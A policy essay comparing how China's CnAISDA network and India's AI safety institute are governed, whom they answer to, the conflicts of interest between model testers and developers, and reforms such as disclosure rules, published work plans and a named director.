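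The network might instead be a registered association, as its English name suggests. Chinese associations normally register with the civil affairs authorities, have a legal representative who can sign for them, and often have a government sponsor. It is unclear whether CnAISDA has any of these. If it has none, a foreign institute would have to sign an agreement with a single member, such as Tsinghua, and the agreement would not bind the other seven. France's INESIA has no legal personality either, but two government bodies publicly lead it.

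Several Chinese agencies could claim control of the network. Singer and colleagues write that the Cyberspace Administration, the science ministry and the industry ministry (MIIT) have together shaped China's AI rules. They expected CnAISDA's eventual place in the bureaucracy to show which of the three had the most influence over AI policy.

The planning commission was still prominent in November 2026, when Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its innovation and high-tech department, said that China was speeding up AI legislation and would set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. According to the Chinese news site ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), Wang also wanted developers and operators to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Someone would have to receive those disclosures and judge how serious they were. CnAISDA's members have the expertise to do this, but companies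 would have good reason to hesitate to send confidential reports of security flaws to a network with no clear legal status.

The security services also have an interest. In September 2026, in a magazine that the Cyberspace Administration publishes, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin called for a system to control AI risks. His concerns included espionage, online political rumours and faster discovery of software flaws (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). Andrew Yao and his colleagues also worry about software flaws, but political rumours are a very different problem from losing control of a frontier model. Foreign institutes would also be much warier of sharing test material with a network under the state security ministry than with one under the science ministry.

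### Does the ambiguity help experts speak freely?

Singer and colleagues describe CnAISDA's government status as deliberately ambiguous, and think this ambiguity gives well-connected experts a better platform. It may also let them speak more freely. Fu had more room to argue than a serving minister would have had, and in the article that announced the network she disagreed with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has warned about releasing powerful models openly. She accepted that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that problems in them are easier to find.

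This defence is reasonable but gives the network too much credit. Yao gave his starkest warning about AI at a Shanghai conference seven months before CnAISDA launched, and Fu had already left the foreign ministry. Both could speak freely because they were eminent professors. The network gave them a larger audience abroad. It also gave them a claim to represent China, which makes it harder to tell when they are speaking only for themselves.

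CnAISDA could say that its experts speak personally and still name someone who handles enquiries, signs agreements and reports to a particular ministry. In the same way, a university professor can speak freely and contradict the government while the university publishes the name of its president and the sources of its money.

Other Chinese networks have visible leaders. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which works with CAICT on safety testing, held its sixteenth plenary meeting in February 2026. SESEC lists the chair of its strategic committee, Wang Jiangping, a former vice minister at MIIT, among those present. A serving MIIT official and the president of CAICT also attended. A company that objected to the alliance's benchmark would know whom to write to. The comparison is imperfect because the alliance deals mostly with one ministry, while CnAISDA's members answer to several.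 But it suggests that China's political system does not prevent a network from having visible leaders.

For most practical purposes, outsiders can hold the individual members to account. Zhou Bowen's laboratory publishes its tests under its own name, so he is the person to ask about an error in them. Accountability is less clear for joint work. CnAISDA has no known official to handle a complaint about a company that broke the revised commitments of 2025, so the complaint would presumably go to CAICT, which led the work on the commitments.

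Public questioning is harder still. Deputies to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, can send suggestions to ministries and receive replies, and citizens can request information from government bodies, but both need to know which body is responsible. Foreign visitors could question the network's experts at the closed meeting in July 2026, but the public could not hear the answers.

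### India's chain of command

India's arrangement is easier to follow, at least on paper. Suppose a university's cell tests a health chatbot and reports that it is safe in Tamil, but the chatbot then gives patients dangerous dosing advice. The university would answer to the hub, which assigned and paid for the work. The hub belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, which answers to MeitY. A member of Parliament could ask the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, what went wrong, and the ministry would have to trace the error back to the people who ran the test.

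Accountability is weakest at the hub. MeitY told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that the Mission "incubated" the institute, but did not mention a director in that description. Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer, has spoken publicly about the institute and may be its head in practice. If so, he divides his attention between the institute and six larger programmes, and is unlikely to read a disputed test report closely.

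The institute's unfinished legal status is less of an obstacle to funding than it might seem. The Digital India Corporation, the government company that houses IndiaAI, is a separate legal entity and could presumably sign agreements until the institute can. The Mission has already selected thirteen safety projects for funding, although the institute is not fully constituted.

Responsibility for spending is less clear. The five-year budget that MeitY gave the committee has no line for the institute, which shares the safety pillar's small allocation with the research projects. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the institute has spent its share, spent nothing or seen its share go to something else. A separate line, even a small one, would let Parliament ask why any money was unspent.

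### The AI Governance and Economic Group

A new layer appeared above the institute in April 2026, when MeitY set up the AI Governance and Economic Group. The group coordinates AI policy across the government. According to Vikaspedia, Vaishnaw chairs it and his junior minister is vice chair. The other eight members are:

- the government's principal scientific adviser and its chief economic adviser
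- the chief executive of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank
- the top civil servants for telecommunications, economic affairs, and science and technology
- a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat
- the top civil servant at MeitY, who convenes the group

A Technology and Policy Expert Committee advises the group on new technologies, risks and regulation.

The group's terms of reference include overseeing national AI governance initiatives, studying new risks and gaps in the law, and developing India's position on AI governance. This would give the group a say over almost anything the institute does, including its work with foreign institutes. But Vikaspedia's account of the group does not mention the institute, so it is unclear whether the institute should report to the group, advise it through the expert committee, or deal only with MeitY.

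The answer may matter less than it seems, because Vaishnaw both heads the ministry that runs the institute and chairs the group that would oversee it. One of his senior officials convenes the group's meetings. The group could still be a useful check, since its security and economic members have no stake in defending the Mission. But the central bank and the health ministry have no seats, although payments and medicine are among the areas where a failed AI system would do the most harm.

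The safety institute's work could easily go unused when the group sorts uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". The group will consider whether India has the necessary data, skills and laws and can help affected workers, but its criteria do not include safety test results. A chatbot for rural clinics could meet all four criteria and still give bad advice in Telugu. The government could fix this by adding test results to the criteria and making the institute responsible for supplying them.

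### What Parliament has asked

Ministers' written replies to members of Parliament about the institute have sometimes been vague. A member who wanted more detail could table a "starred" question, which a minister answers aloud and members can follow with supplementary questions.

The Standing Committee can go into more detail because it can call officials and demand written evidence. It has 31 seats for members of both houses, some of them from opposition parties. MeitY's representatives appeared before it five times between January 2025 and January 2026 during its inquiry into AI. The committee presented its report to both houses on 30 March 2026.

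The inquiry produced useful budget figures but little new information about the institute. MeitY wrote in its evidence that the institute had already been launched and, in the next sentence, that it "will be set up". It also called the Paris summit of February 2025 recent, so it probably wrote the evidence more than a year before the committee published it. The committee could have asked for an update when officials appeared again in January 2026, but either it did not ask about this passage or the published text does not reflect the answer.

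The committee's recommendations concentrated on other things. The *Standing Committee Report Summary* by PRS, an independent legislative research group in New Delhi, lists data centres, AI courses in schools and colleges, and age limits for some online platforms. It also says the committee wanted the government to explore a comprehensive law against the misuse of AI. The summary does not mention the safety institute, but it is short and leaves out most of the report. Ministries normally have three months to tell a committee what they have done about its recommendations, which gives the committee a regular opportunity to return to the subject.

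Citizens can also ask MeitY for its records on the institute under India's Right to Information Act, although the ministry can withhold material whose release would harm national security. A private company that became a partner would normally fall outside the Act, so the public might have to rely on whatever the company had sent to the hub.

### A delayed consultation paper

New legislation could settle some of these questions. On 8 October 2026 Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. According to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), he called safety in the use of AI its most important point and wanted to combine technology with law. He also said industry would have to take the main responsibility for dealing with AI risks.

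Two weeks later he said those risks now justified a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) notes that the government had said only months earlier it did not yet need a law covering all sectors. The paper had not appeared by 6 December, when Hindustan Times reported that MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models.

That is a believable reason, given how quickly models' cyber abilities improved during the autumn. But it also shows why a ministry needs a technical body that follows models continuously. Otherwise each new release can force officials to rewrite their plans.

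If industry takes the main responsibility, somebody outside industry has to check its claims. The institute would be an obvious choice, but it would need new powers to inspect companies. A law could give those powers to the institute, or to an existing regulator and leave the institute to do the testing. The second option would suit the companies and officials who did not want the institute to become a regulator. Nothing public yet shows which option the government prefers, or whether the paper will discuss the institute.

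### Testers who also build or pay for models

Both countries have put people who judge AI models close to people who make them. In China, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory both develop and test models. Tsinghua has links with Z.AI, which grew out of a Tsinghua research group. CAICT depends on the companies it tests to volunteer their models.

Such ties could bias a result in either direction. In a test of cyberattack skills, a high score is a warning to governments but also evidence that a model is good at programming. A laboratory might therefore be tempted to make its own model look strong to customers or harmless to regulators. The Shanghai laboratory's February 2026 cyber rankings covered ten models, none of them its own. The laboratory avoided the most obvious problem, grading its own work, but it still graded competitors, and readers learned nothing about its own models.

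In India the conflict lies mainly in the budget. The IndiaAI Mission allocates ₹1,971.37 crore to its Innovation Centre, which supports Indian-built models, about 96 times what it allocates to the whole safety pillar. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported in November that the government might ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems. If it does, the same government will pay for the models, encourage customers to use them and house the institute that tests them.

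The policy has a sound justification, because a foreign government can cut off access to foreign models, as Washington briefly did in June 2026. But it makes unfavourable test results more awkward for officials. An official who had urged the armed forces to adopt an Indian model would not welcome a report that the model leaked secrets. Choosing easier tests, or postponing publication until the developer had released a better version, could avoid the embarrassment without anyone falsifying results.

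Keeping the testers close to the funders also has an advantage, because the Mission could make safety testing before release a condition of its support for a model. This would give it the early access that testers elsewhere have to negotiate. It is unclear whether its agreements with developers include such a condition.

MeitY's pilot benchmark of July 2026 is a small example of both the conflict of interest and a remedy. One of the top scorers on public services came from Sarvam, a company the Mission has supported. There is no sign that the ministry favoured it, and sceptics can rerun the questions because the code is public. The Shanghai laboratory's use of public testing software also helps outsiders check its results, though private test questions limit how much they can repeat.

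Publishing methods is the clearest safeguard either country has in practice. India's hub decides who does what, so it could also keep a company away from tests of its own products. It is not publicly known whether either body has written rules on conflicts of interest.

### What the networks could adopt

The cheapest improvement would be to require testers to disclose, with every published test, whether they build competing models, receive money from the developer or sell certificates to it. Disclosure would not remove a conflict of interest, but it would help readers decide which results to check first. For high-stakes tests, a second member of the network could repeat a sample of the work. CnAISDA has at least two members that could do this, and India's hub could make it a condition of its grants.

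A published work plan would do more to make leaders answerable. It would list each assignment, the institution doing it and when the results are due. If a result was late, outsiders would know whom to ask about it. Sensitive projects could appear under a general heading, such as "cyber tests of open models", without details that would help an attacker. Organisations seldom volunteer to publish such a plan because it lets everyone see their failures.

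CnAISDA also needs a small secretariat, even if only two or three people, to answer letters, keep records and prepare the plan. Tsinghua could employ them, but all eight members would need some say over their work, or the others would see the secretariat as a Tsinghua office. The headship could rotate among the members each year, which would preserve the balance the founders wanted. Each head would have little time to learn the job, so the permanent staff would have to be good.

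Naming a head is useful only if that person controls money or can assign work. A director of CnAISDA with neither power could not prevent missed deadlines. The members would have to give the director at least a small joint fund, and the government would have to say which ministry could dismiss the director, which would make the network less ambiguous.

India has an easier opportunity, because the government probably still has to write the order that formally sets up its institute. The order could name a director, give the institute its own budget line and require an annual report to Parliament. It could also let the director publish test results without first asking the officials who fund Indian models.
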